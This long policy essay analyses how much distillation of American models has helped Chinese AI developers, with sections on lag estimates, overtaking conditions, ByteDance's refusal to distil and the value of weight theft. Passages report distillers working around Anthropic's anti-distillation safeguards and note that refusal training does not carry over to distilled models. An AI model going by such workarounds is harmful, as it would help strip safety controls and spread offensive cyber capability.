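Most of these replies address whether distillation is wrong, not whether it happened. Some of the evidence that it happened comes from Chinese academics, who have concluded that Chinese developers distilled Western models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. Chinese models also sometimes introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but that is poor evidence of distillation, because a model can pick up the habit from chatbot answers posted online.

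### How far behind they are

If distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up, the effect should appear in their lag. Most estimates look backwards and ask how long ago the American frontier was as good as the best Chinese model is now. One can also look forwards and ask how long China will take to reach today's frontier. When both sides improve steadily, the two are related by

$$\text{forward lag} = \text{backward lag} \times \frac{\text{American rate of progress}}{\text{Chinese rate of progress}}$$

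so the forward lag is longer whenever the follower is also slower.

"As good as" needs a common scale. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks by assuming that a model's score on each depends on a single underlying capability. In its usual form, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all of these values together from the available scores, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests.

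According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Other estimates are narrower or use different tests. The UK's AI Security Institute measured the lag on cyber tasks alone, and NDTV reported its result in July. Just after Kimi K3 was released that month, scaling01 estimated its position using both the ECI and the Artificial Analysis Index, a popular ranking that gives 58% of its weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a comparison by Epoch AI in late November, and the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours cited a figure in December.

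| Estimate | What it compares | Backward lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models on the ECI since 2023 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the ECI (preliminary) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis Index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
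| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |
| 80,000 Hours, December 2026 | Best Chinese models on dozens of tests | 6.5 |

Kimi K3's two rows describe the same model in the same week, yet one lag is more than three times the other. Moonshot's model was strong on the kind of work the Artificial Analysis Index favours, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. scaling01 also estimated the future lag, and expected Chinese models to reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview about eleven months after Anthropic released it to selected organisations in April 2026.

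All these estimates date a model by its release, which probably understates the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to that lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. For example, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch. A lag of six or seven months between public models could therefore mean a lag of eight or nine months between the best models each side has.

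### How much of the catching up is distillation

Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. The Hindustan Times, which puts the present gap at three to six months, reports his estimate but not his reasoning. The Institute for Progress (IFP), also in Washington, reached a similar estimate, and ChinaTalk explains how.

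IFP puts the leading American companies' computing power at about 16 times that of the leading Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP thinks this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation is worth 6.5 months, using evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1's students.

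The arithmetic is easier to judge when written out. If every doubling of compute buys the same number of months, then a compute advantage of $R$ gives a lead of

$$L = 13 \times \frac{\log R}{\log 16} = 3.25 \times \log_2 R$$

months. A saving of 6.5 months is two doublings, so IFP is in effect treating distillation as a fourfold increase in Chinese compute, which is how 80,000 Hours describes it too. That agrees with Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving. But the answer is sensitive to that guess. If distillation is worth only twice the compute, it saves 3.3 months, and if it is worth ten times the compute, it saves 10.8. The R1 experiments can't narrow this down much, because their students were small models learning mostly mathematics and code from a far larger one, which is where distillation does best.

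IFP's figures fit the observed lag, since a compute advantage worth 13 months minus the 6.5 months saved by distillation leaves 6.5 months. But Chinese companies save time in other ways too. ChinaTalk says that training data and RL environments often become much cheaper a few months after the frontier companies first buy them, and that research ideas spread. It therefore thinks following the Americans saves somewhat more than 6.5 months in total. Saving more than 6.5 of the 13 months would leave a shorter lag than the one observed. So either the compute advantage is worth more than 13 months, or distillation saves less than IFP thinks and the other channels make up the difference. The fit with the observed lag doesn't show which explanation is right.

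Since early 2025, the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a regular cycle of distilling and releasing models explains this steady lag better than independent innovation does. But under IFP's formula, the lag would also be steady without any distillation, as long as the ratio of American to Chinese compute stayed the same. Copying published methods would produce a steady lag too. The size of the lag still needs explaining, and that requires a good estimate of how large it would have been without distillation.

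The September figures strengthen the inference by CNAS (2026) that companies wouldn't take so much trouble unless distillation helped them. Alibaba reached nearly 3 million exchanges in a day and carried on after Anthropic closed its first set of accounts. It clearly valued Claude's answers, but this doesn't show that distillation's effect is as large as "half the gap".

Several people who know the field think distillation contributed less. Beren calls it helpful but far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and strongly disagrees that losing access would halt or substantially slow that progress. Lambert, in Interconnects, describes the benefits as "very jagged", large where a developer lacks a full training process for some capability and smaller elsewhere. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, attributes much of Kimi K3's success to Moonshot's talent, infrastructure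 and resources, according to ABP Live. Toner (2026) told the Senate there was strong evidence that Chinese companies extract capabilities from American models, but that evidence doesn't measure how much the practice helps them. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they decide on new restrictions.

People with inside knowledge disagree as well. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and their answers match their sides' interests.

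### Why the record can't settle it

Nobody is likely to pay for training the same large model with and without outputs from American models, so we can only look for patterns, such as Chinese models being strongest in whatever their developers distilled most. ChinaTalk finds this pattern in agentic coding, where China appears to be closest to the United States. Agentic coding was the focus of MiniMax's distillation campaign and a main target of Alibaba's.

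The same pattern would appear even if distillation did nothing. Customers pay for coding, so a company that wants to sell a coding model will collect Claude's answers about code and also devote its best engineers, its RL and its own data to code. The evidence from Kimi K3 is ambiguous for the same reason. In February Anthropic listed agentic work, coding and vision among Moonshot's targets, and 32 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3 five months later fall into those categories. Moonshot may have become good at these things by copying Claude, or it may equally have sent Claude questions about things it was already working on.

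The timing of Chinese progress is hardly more useful as evidence. scaling01 looked for the point when this progress became unnaturally fast and found that it had outpaced American progress on the Artificial Analysis Index since some time between August and October 2025. Large-scale distillation might have begun then, but scaling01 doesn't consider this a particularly good estimate and suggests other explanations, such as that catching up is easier than leading and that developers can see which skills the index tests and train for them. The agencies' claim that distillation goes back to at least late 2024 also makes a sudden start in 2025 less plausible.

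A better comparison would be between a capability that a company distilled and a similar one that it cared about equally but did not distill. Only the companies could identify such a pair.

### Two models that beat American ones

GLM 5.1 and Kimi K3 are the usual examples of Chinese models that are not just inferior copies. Whether each one is a good example depends on how much of its lead could have come from a teacher model.

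In Lebovic's security tests, which included taking over accounts at a major American bank, GLM 5.1 beat Opus 4.6, its alleged teacher. Lebovic says Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus did too. A small Qwen 3.6 model that can run on a laptop in compressed form also beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios. Such results were new in the spring of 2026. The large Qwen 3.5 model had done very badly on the same tests despite good scores on public benchmarks.

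Zhipu released GLM 5.1 within about two months of Opus 4.6, so it had time to distil the model, though not much. It is less certain that it did. Anthropic's February disclosure did not mention Zhipu, and the exchanges Anthropic counted in September date from June and July, months after GLM 5.1 came out. The case for Qwen is clearer, since Anthropic says that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If both Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 learned from Claude, then either Alibaba distilled far more effectively the second time or something else caused the jump between them.

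Even if GLM 5.1 was distilled from Opus 4.6, imitation alone doesn't explain its lead over that model. Zhipu could have gained that lead by training only on the teacher's successful attacks, by using several teachers, or through its own RL. Part of the lead could also come from fewer refusals rather than greater skill, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some hacking work and says these safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model. Some of the hacking skill that the two models share could have come from a teacher that was never asked about hacking. Anthropic says its research found that distilling general reasoning can improve a model's cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about cybersecurity.

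Zhipu's later GLM 5.3 gives firmer evidence of copying. Anthropic says that before the release, Zhipu wrote hacking challenges based on public lists of weaknesses, had another American company's best model solve them and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. Zhipu then reported that GLM 5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws in code, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* stresses that this is only one measure, and nobody had independently verified the result. If the result holds up, distillation very likely contributed. But Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, so it was not the teacher. Zhipu also wrote the challenges itself, and could have used them for RL as well.

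Kimi K3 caused more alarm. The day after Moonshot announced the model on 16 July, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), though the article also noted that K3 might reflect the power of American technology. K3 beat every American model to first place on WebDev Arena, which ranks models by the web pages they build. It tied with Fable 5 for first place on KernelBench, which tests whether a model can write fast kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips. A model that writes them well makes AI research and operation cheaper.

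Kimi K3 came out soon after the American models it competed with: seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5 and 49 days after Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A week was too short for Moonshot to distil anything substantial from GPT-5.6 Sol. MiniMax's quick switch in February shows that a developer can start collecting a new model's answers within a day, so seven weeks might have been enough for Moonshot to use Opus 4.8 in the last stages of training. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late, and Anthropic describes only Zhipu as trying to distil it. The likely teachers were therefore Opus models, which Moonshot used heavily from May to July, although some of its 23 million exchanges with them must have come after K3's release.

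So a teacher could explain how K3 reached roughly the level of Opus 4.8 in these fields, but hardly how it went beyond that. The rest probably came from Moonshot's own training. Kernels suit RL unusually well, because a program can check that a kernel gives the right result and time how fast it runs. People judge web pages partly by how they look, which a developer can also train for directly. K3 is also very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot had to pre-train it regardless of what it learned from Claude. None of this shows how K3 would have done without a teacher. It might have been almost as good, or it might have started RL at too low a level to reach the same performance by July.

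### A test under way

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation much harder. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data that distillers harvest from Claude by 90–99%. OpenAI says that testers it asked to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. The Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue.

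If the measures work, the two sides should expect the lag to change differently. IFP's figures imply that it would grow from 6.5 months towards 13. Khan's estimate implies just under 6 to 12 months, depending on where the gap started. Anthropic has predicted an American lead of 12 to 24 months if the United States both stops distillation and closes the loopholes in its chip controls. Beren should expect the lag to stay roughly the same. Lambert's account implies that it would grow unevenly, mostly in fields where Chinese developers have no training process of their own. Interconnected expects new suppliers of training data to appear in China, so it should expect the lag to grow for a while and then shrink.

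None of this will happen quickly. If Chinese developers progress at half the American rate once they lose access, the lag will grow by half a month every month and take 13 months to double from 6.5 months to 13. After two months it will have grown by only one month, far too little to notice in a measure that has ranged from 4 months to 14. The models that Chinese companies released in the autumn had also finished most of their training before the new measures. GLM 5.3 is one of them, so its lag of six to seven months is not evidence about the effect of the cut-off. Neither is the 6.5-month lag that 80,000 Hours gave in December.

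In late November, Tom's Hardware saw signs that Chinese developers were in trouble. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. However, Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models, and Washington had just tightened the rules on renting American chips to Chinese companies in other Asian countries. Zhipu reportedly postponed releases because it had fewer chips. Reduced access to chips seriously complicates the test, because by IFP's formula, halving Chinese compute would by itself add 3.25 months to the lag, half of what IFP expects from ending distillation altogether.

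A lag that stayed the same would be ambiguous too, because the measures may not have cut off much harvesting. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects, and it expects distillers to find ways around the new safeguards. They can also use other sources. When Fable's safeguards frustrated Zhipu's attempts to distil that model's cyber skills, Zhipu turned to another American company's model. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Even removing 99% of the 151 million exchanges Alibaba harvested in three months would leave 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of samples DeepSeek used to train R1's students. Anthropic says that a significant gain requires fewer exchanges than these companies harvested.

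Comparing companies would help separate the two causes. A shortage of chips affects every Chinese developer that rents them abroad, while the new safeguards matter most to those that relied on Claude and GPT. ByteDance, which banned distillation of other companies' models in July, should lose little from the safeguards. If Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu fall further behind American developers in 2027 and also lose ground to ByteDance, distillation was probably important to them. If all four fall behind by about the same amount, chips are the more likely cause.

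## Whether a follower that distils can overtake

Premise 4 is that the frontier has moved by the time the copy is ready. This is true whenever the leaders are making progress, but it keeps a follower behind only if the frontier moves further than the follower's own work takes it. Suppose the frontier gains $g$ points a year on an index of capability, and a follower distils the best model and releases its own $L$ years later. If the copy matches its teacher and the follower's own work adds another $h$ points, the follower overtakes only if

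$$h > g \times L$$

On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the frontier has recently risen by about 15 points a year. To overtake it, a follower whose model appears six months after its teacher must therefore score more than 7.5 points above that teacher, because the leaders gain that much in half a year.

In practice it may need more. The copy may fall short of its teacher by $s$ points, and the leaders may have an unreleased model that is $w$ years ahead of the one the follower can query. The condition then becomes

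$$h > g \times (L + w) + s$$

The table shows how the requirement changes, assuming a perfect copy ($s = 0$). The last row uses ChinaTalk's estimate that unreleased models add about two months to the American lead.

| Case | Frontier's gain per year | Delay | Points the follower must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 15 | 6 months | 7.5 |
| Frontier slows to half its pace | 7.5 | 6 months | 3.75 |
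| Frontier doubles its pace | 30 | 6 months | 15 |
| Copy ready in half the time | 15 | 3 months | 3.75 |
| Best models two months ahead of public ones | 15 | 6 months | 10 |

A shorter delay may help less than the table suggests, because it also gives the follower less time to make its own improvements. If the follower's own work adds $r$ points a year throughout the delay, then $h = rL$. The delay cancels and the simple condition becomes $r > g$, so the follower has to make original progress faster than the leaders do. A shorter delay helps only with improvements that are ready to use, such as a better network design that the follower has already tested.

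A follower that has recently copied a leading model could still take the lead with one large invention, though perhaps not for long. In the starting case, an invention worth 10 points would put the follower 2.5 points ahead. The leaders would close that gap in two months, or sooner if they copied the invention.

In late 2026, Chinese models trailed the frontier by six or seven months, or about 8 points if the frontier advances 15 points a year. That gap already reflects whatever improvements Chinese developers add beyond distillation. To catch up, they would have to add about 8 points more than they do now or release their models much sooner after the teacher models come out.

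### Why copying may keep a follower second

The Soviet computer industry shows the risk of copying without adding anything. The newsletter AI Under Heaven retells a story from Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, in which a Soviet official gave engineers a smuggled American chip and told them to copy it "one-for-one, without any deviations". Miller argues that this policy condemned the Soviet Union to second place. In the condition above, the order amounts to setting $h$ to zero, so the engineers could not have overtaken the United States however quickly they worked.

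AI Under Heaven says Chinese AI developers lead the world in research on making models more efficient, and gives the example of DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention, a design that reduces the memory a model needs while it writes an answer. But it argues that most of these inventions help to build products that imitate American ones. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has similarly complained that Chinese breakthroughs have optimised AI models without developing the principles behind them.

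Followers can also depend on the leaders for direction. A source told AI Under Heaven that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably now be working on self-driving cars. Before ChatGPT came out, the company was considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that unless China moved from imitation to originality, it would "forever be a follower". He said this before the large distillation campaigns that American companies allege, so he probably meant imitation in general.

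In October 2026, an Economist article republished in the Hindustan Times compared China to a water-skier behind an American speedboat. The skier may at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it, and speeds up or slows down when the boat does.

The water-skier comparison fits a company that only distils. It fits Chinese developers less well, because a water-skier has no engine and these developers do their own pre-training, RL and research. A reader of AI Under Heaven suggested a racing car instead, whose driver stays close behind the leader to save fuel, then pulls out to pass. The second car can overtake, but only if it is fast enough without the leader's slipstream.

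Interconnected takes a view between the two. Its writer once suggested to Lambert that allowing some distillation might help keep a competitor behind, since a student model can never be more capable than its teacher. The experiments with filtered answers and rewards show that this limit on students is too strong. But he also thinks that people still build AI, and that hardworking people can surpass their teachers, whether or not the teaching continues.

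### ByteDance's refusal

In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, told its AI division, Seed, not to distil other companies' models. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese outlet LatePost, translated by AI Under Heaven, he argued that distillation merely replicates what Claude can already do. He said it would "at best, allow us to continually close the gap", and that truly surpassing the leaders would be difficult.

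According to The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation The Paper reports*, Zhang also called for delayed gratification instead of using others' output to climb the leaderboards, and thought distillation gets in the way of real long-term breakthroughs.

The American outlet The Information reported another explanation from people close to ByteDance, who said one reason was the company's troubled history with the US government over TikTok. But according to Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*, the Chinese journalist Luo Yihang reported that TikTok carried "almost zero" weight in the decision. Luo, who also relied on anonymous sources, traced the policy to April 2023, when ByteDance began checking how staff used OpenAI's GPT models and barred GPT-written text from its training data. It later tested whether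 its own models' answers resembled GPT's, partly to catch data annotators who had secretly used GPT.

Luo's sources describe three internal debates after that. DeepSeek-R1 prompted the first in early 2025. The second came around the end of that year, when American companies were installing Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which ByteDance could not buy. Researchers who favoured distillation argued that better data could make up for weaker chips, and that a frontier model's answers would show them which approaches worked, so they wouldn't have to use compute to test every one.

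The third debate began in July 2026 because Moonshot had built Kimi K3, a better language model than ByteDance's, with less money and fewer chips. As a compromise, some researchers proposed that Seed distil only open-weight models, which it could run on its own servers without breaking an American company's terms. Zhang refused that too. Seed may still distil ByteDance's own models, and TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says ByteDance's Seed team won't rely on AI distillation* (2026) cautions that the report of his remarks did not describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation.

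The early date doesn't rule out the TikTok explanation. TikTok was already in trouble in Washington by April 2023, a month after its chief executive testified before Congress. The refusal to distil open-weight models doesn't rule it out either. The White House had accused Moonshot of training K3 on Claude, so learning from K3 could also have caused trouble for ByteDance. Zhang may well have had both reasons.

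ByteDance employees told The Information that Zhang's refusal to distil was one reason the company's language models trailed those of other Chinese developers, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI競爭白熱化！張一鳴喊「拒絕蒸餾」*. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, notes that several smaller companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation have passed ByteDance. In November, Zhang reportedly told staff that ByteDance would not match OpenAI and Anthropic until 2029 or 2030 at the earliest, according to 第一财经's *张一鸣再发声谈字节AI* (2026). ByteDance can wait because, as the Hindustan Times points out, it has other sources of revenue, which some of its rivals lack.

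ByteDance refused to distil and fell behind poorer companies that allegedly did, which is some evidence that distillation helps companies catch up. It isn't yet evidence about overtaking, because neither ByteDance nor those companies have overtaken the Americans in language models. ByteDance has competed at the global frontier in video generation. Pekingnology says the company trained its Seedance 2.0 video model on large numbers of Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip made for the Chinese market, so a shortage of good chips evidently doesn't rule out first-rate work in every field.

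### How distillation could weaken original work

Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training at ByteDance, gave the most specific argument for the ban on distillation at a scholarship ceremony on 3 December. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 printed the speech in full (*字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”*, 2026). Zhu conceded that distillation is the easiest way to release a strong model within a few months. But he expects it to become less useful as models do more of their thinking in internal computation instead of readable text.

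His more important objection is that distillation hides whether a developer's own work is any good. Suppose a team changes how it pre-trains its base model and then adds several trillion tokens of high-quality distilled data in post-training. The finished model improves a lot, but the team can't tell how much the pre-training change contributed. If this happens in every generation, the team never builds up the methods and experience it needs to invent something. Distillation would then raise the follower's starting point each generation but lower $h$.

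A developer can reduce this problem by testing the base model before adding the distilled data, or by training a second version without that data. Both take time, and training a second version also takes compute, so a company in a hurry may do neither. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some developers distilled Claude instead of building their own infrastructure "just to be fast".

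The restrictions that American companies introduced in the autumn of 2026 might reveal such neglect. unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026) quotes an X user who says that Chinese teams realised only after losing access how much time and money they had spent on distillation, and how far this had set back other stages of their research. That is one person's opinion about a news article that its publisher has since deleted. The article quoted an unnamed researcher who said that getting useful data might now take ten attempts instead of one.

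There is also evidence against Zhu's argument. His speech mentions Hyper-Connections, which ByteDance proposed in 2024 as a way to widen the path by which information flows through a network. DeepSeek later developed the idea and used it in V4. So a company that Anthropic accuses of distillation could still do original work, and it could build on an invention by a company that refused to distil. The speech was also partly a recruiting pitch to young researchers, and ByteDance has a strong incentive to present its refusal as a strength. But Zhu admitted that the choice might hurt ByteDance badly and cause it to fall behind.

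Zhu also said that, according to industry speculation, the leading American companies may pre-train on close to 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them written by models. Chinese companies use several times less. If the about 190 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in its September report were as long as the earlier ones, they would contain roughly 2 to 5 trillion tokens. That is at most about 5% of the model-written text that Zhu thinks a single frontier developer may use, and it was divided among five companies. Distilled data may be far more valuable per token, but there isn't nearly enough of it to replace the leaders' pre-training data.

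### Drawing level before passing

A follower has to catch up before it can overtake, so anything that shortens its lag might help it take the lead later. Epoch AI also gives a financial reason why a follower might overtake. Research costs are the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable, and a follower that learns from the leaders avoids some of those costs. It can spend the savings on its own inventions or more computing power.

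*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2001) models this idea in industries with two competing firms. Each innovation moves a firm forward one step, and a firm that is behind must catch up with the leader before it can compete for the lead. Both firms choose how much to spend on research, and the one behind also has some chance of copying a step for free.

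If the follower innovates at rate $x$, copies at rate $c$, and the leader innovates at rate $y$, the gap tends to close when

$$x + c > y$$

Once the firms are level, there is nothing left to copy, so $c$ falls to zero and research alone decides who moves ahead. Copying therefore helps a follower only until it draws level, at which point it could overtake through research.

In the model, firms that are level use the same technology and have the same research costs, so each is equally likely to make the next advance. But the Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has a 16-fold advantage over China in compute. If each side's chance of making the next advance were proportional to its compute, Chinese developers would make it about one time in 17. If the chance rose only with the square root of compute, because each additional experiment adds less than the one before, they would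 make it one time in five. In that case, a follower that had drawn level would have a real but less than even chance of taking the lead.

In the model, a little copying almost always speeds up an industry's progress, because firms try hardest to get ahead when they are level with their rivals. But too much copying slows progress by making inventions less profitable. Very successful distillation could therefore lower $g$ by discouraging the leaders from investing, which would make overtaking easier. American developers' enormous spending on new data centres suggests that this hasn't happened yet.

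Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993) explain in *Leapfrogging in International Competition* how one country might take technological leadership from another. Their model assumes that producers get better at a technology by using it, and that this experience stays within the country. When a new technology appears, it is at first less productive than the old one in the leader's experienced hands, so the leader has no reason to switch. The lagging country has less experience to give up and lower wages, which make the new technology worth trying. It takes the lead if four conditions hold:

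- The difference in wages is large.
- The new technology looks worse than the old one at first.
- Experience with the old technology is of little use with the new one.
- The new technology eventually becomes much more productive.

AI meets these conditions only in part. Like the leader in the model, frontier companies may be reluctant to switch methods because, as Epoch AI notes, a failed training run costs them more. But they can try a new method without giving up the old one, as OpenAI did with reasoning models. Knowledge of AI also crosses borders easily, contrary to the model's assumption.

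Distillation contributes little to this kind of leapfrogging. A follower that has found a technology the leaders aren't using has no teacher for it, since distilling the leaders' models only teaches the old technology. At most, distillation could help fund the search for a new technology by keeping the follower's current products competitive. The two models therefore suggest that a follower expecting gradual progress benefits from copying until it draws level, while one hoping for a new technology may benefit more from exploring by itself.

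A country can both distil and pursue original methods, because its companies can make different choices. ByteDance can develop its own methods while Alibaba and Moonshot distil, and China takes the lead if any one of them succeeds. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can learn from the result, including companies that never used Claude. ByteDance has refused these gains, but it and its competitors can still read each other's published research.

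Even Anthropic, which campaigns against distillation, doesn't explain in *2028* (2026) how distillation would put China ahead of the United States in capability. The essay warns that China could catch up and even overtake the United States if Washington neither tightens chip controls nor stops distillation. In its detailed scenario, though, Chinese models are still a few months behind, and China gains its advantage mainly by putting them to use faster and selling them more cheaply abroad. In that scenario, China also has more chips and continues to use American models for research.

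### When AI does the research

All these comparisons assume that people do most of the research. As AI systems take over more of it, both $g$ and $h$ could grow quickly, and this is the largest uncertainty about who can overtake.

Faster research could widen the leaders' margin. If AI assistants doubled the pace of the leaders' research but didn't speed up the follower's, the frontier would gain 30 points a year instead of 15, and a follower six months behind would have to add 15 points instead of 7.5 to catch up. Epoch AI thinks AI assistance could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same, because frontier companies can run more copies of the best models. Anthropic expects the leaders' advantage to compound as more compute yields better methods, and models trained with those methods help build their successors.

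A follower might keep up by distilling the ability to do research. If its own assistants also doubled its pace, the work that used to add 7.5 points would add 15. This would cancel the leaders' new advantage and return the follower to its original position. To gain an advantage, the follower would have to use its assistants better than the leaders use theirs, or run more of them.

Independence could still matter a lot. AI Under Heaven argues that if Chinese developers distilled a model capable of improving itself, China would never need to copy the United States again. Cutting off access to American models would then come too late. CNAS shares this concern and wants to stop distillation before AI begins to speed up its own development. It notes that MiniMax already claims its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

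A follower's chance of overtaking depends partly on whether research ability can be distilled. Distillation works best where a program can check the answers, but a research project may take weeks and have no clear right answer. Researchers at Chinese companies told the Hindustan Times that self-improving AI may need sophisticated infrastructure that distillers won't have. The leaders also have good reason to keep their best research models to themselves, so followers may be unable to distil them. But a follower can benefit from the research skills of a model it hasn't distilled by using it as a research assistant, which Anthropic says Chinese developers already do.

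The other uncertainty is how much research by AI depends on compute. If progress comes mainly from large experiments, a company with 16 times as much compute will extend its lead, and distillation will be much less useful for overtaking it. If progress comes mainly from good ideas that take little compute to test, a follower with equally capable assistants could find some of them first, and a single well-timed distillation could be enough to give it a chance of overtaking. Nobody has shown which is closer to the truth for AI systems that can do most of the research themselves.

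### If the frontier paused

The same question matters for proposals to slow AI development. The Trump administration has been reluctant to slow AI down in case China gains an advantage. But the Hindustan Times suggests that if Chinese developers depend on American models, China might not overtake the United States even if American development slowed. AI Under Heaven likewise suggests that the slowdown Sam Altman and Anthropic have called for may not be a bad thing, since the United States is likely to stay ahead as long as Chinese companies feel pressure to copy it.

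A pause at the frontier would probably slow followers, though it wouldn't stop them. They would lose new teacher models and guidance about what works. Epoch AI describes how one company's breakthrough shows others that something is possible, and they then focus on reproducing it. Without a leader to follow, they would have to explore more directions themselves and would waste more compute on bad ones.

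But followers could still improve through their own RL while the leaders paused. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL and no teacher, and a developer with RL tasks and chips can do the same. A complete pause sets $g$ to zero in the overtaking condition, so once a follower draws level, it needs only a small improvement of its own to take the lead. The time it needs to draw level is the gap divided by its own rate of progress. With a gap of 8 points, that would be about 13 months for a follower progressing at half the recent American pace, and just over two years at a quarter of the American pace.

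Those times could be too long, because followers could close much of the gap during the pause by continuing to distil the leaders' existing models. The times would be too short if followers made most of their recent progress by learning from new American models, since their own rate would then be well below half. Either way, a pause of a few months looks much less risky for the American lead than one of several years.

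What the leaders pause also matters. If they stop training but keep selling access to their current models, followers can keep learning from those models while the frontier doesn't advance, which gives them the best chance to catch up. If the leaders keep training but stop releasing models, followers have no new models to learn from while the frontier keeps advancing, and overtaking becomes harder than it would be without a pause.

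## How much weight theft adds for a rival state

A state that steals a frontier model's weights gets the finished model and doesn't have to imitate it. What that is worth depends on what the state could have had anyway. Let $C_1(t)$ be the capability of the best model it can use $t$ months after the theft, and $C_0(t)$ the capability of the best model it would have had on the same date without stealing anything. The added value of the theft is

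$$V(t) = C_1(t) - C_0(t)$$

The state can distil, download open-weight models and do its own research whether or not it steals a model. Its gain from theft is therefore only what the stolen model adds to $C_0$, the capability it would have without the theft.

All four premises affect how much theft adds to distillation. If a weak base model holds a student back (premise 1), a state without a good base has more to gain from theft. A thief skips the pre-training and RL that a distiller must still do (premise 2), but still needs chips to run the model. A distiller can learn only from models it can query, and copying alone rarely takes it past them (premise 3), whereas a thief can take a model that nobody outside the company has used. The frontier also moves while a distiller trains its copy (premise 4). A stolen model needs no such training, but it too falls behind as the frontier advances after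 the theft.

In the simplest case, the thief runs the stolen model and otherwise carries on as before. If its own models trail the frontier by $L$ months and the frontier gains $g$ points a month, then

$$V(t) = g\,(L - t)$$

until its own models reach the stolen model's level after $L$ months, when the benefit ends. In late 2026 Chinese models were about 6.5 months behind, and the frontier was gaining about 1.25 points a month on Epoch AI's index. Stealing the best public model would have put China about 8 points above where it would otherwise have been, and the benefit would have run out in six and a half months.

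A longer lag makes the benefit both larger and longer-lasting, so the total over time, $gL^2/2$, grows with the square of the lag. The Institute for Progress thinks that China would be 13 months behind without distillation. A theft would then have brought a benefit of 16 points at first, which would have lasted 13 months and been four times as large in total as at China's current lag. On these figures, by halving China's lag, distillation has removed three quarters of what China could gain from a theft.

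The sum counts every point equally, whenever it comes. But timing would matter to a state that wants a model for one cyberattack, since it might need the best model for only a few weeks.

### Is distillation already theft of the weights?

Some people think distillers already have most of what a thief would get. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told The Economist in February 2026 (republished by Mint) that "China is, in effect, stealing the weights of our best AI models". Wildeford similarly calls distillation "essentially stealing American tech" in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. If McGuire were literally right, $V$ would be close to zero, because a state that distils would gain almost nothing more by stealing the weights.

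Toner takes nearly the opposite position. She told the Senate that distillation cannot take a model wholesale, and that most people in the field regard weights as the most important intellectual property an AI company has to protect. Whoever steals them can also modify the model and build on it.

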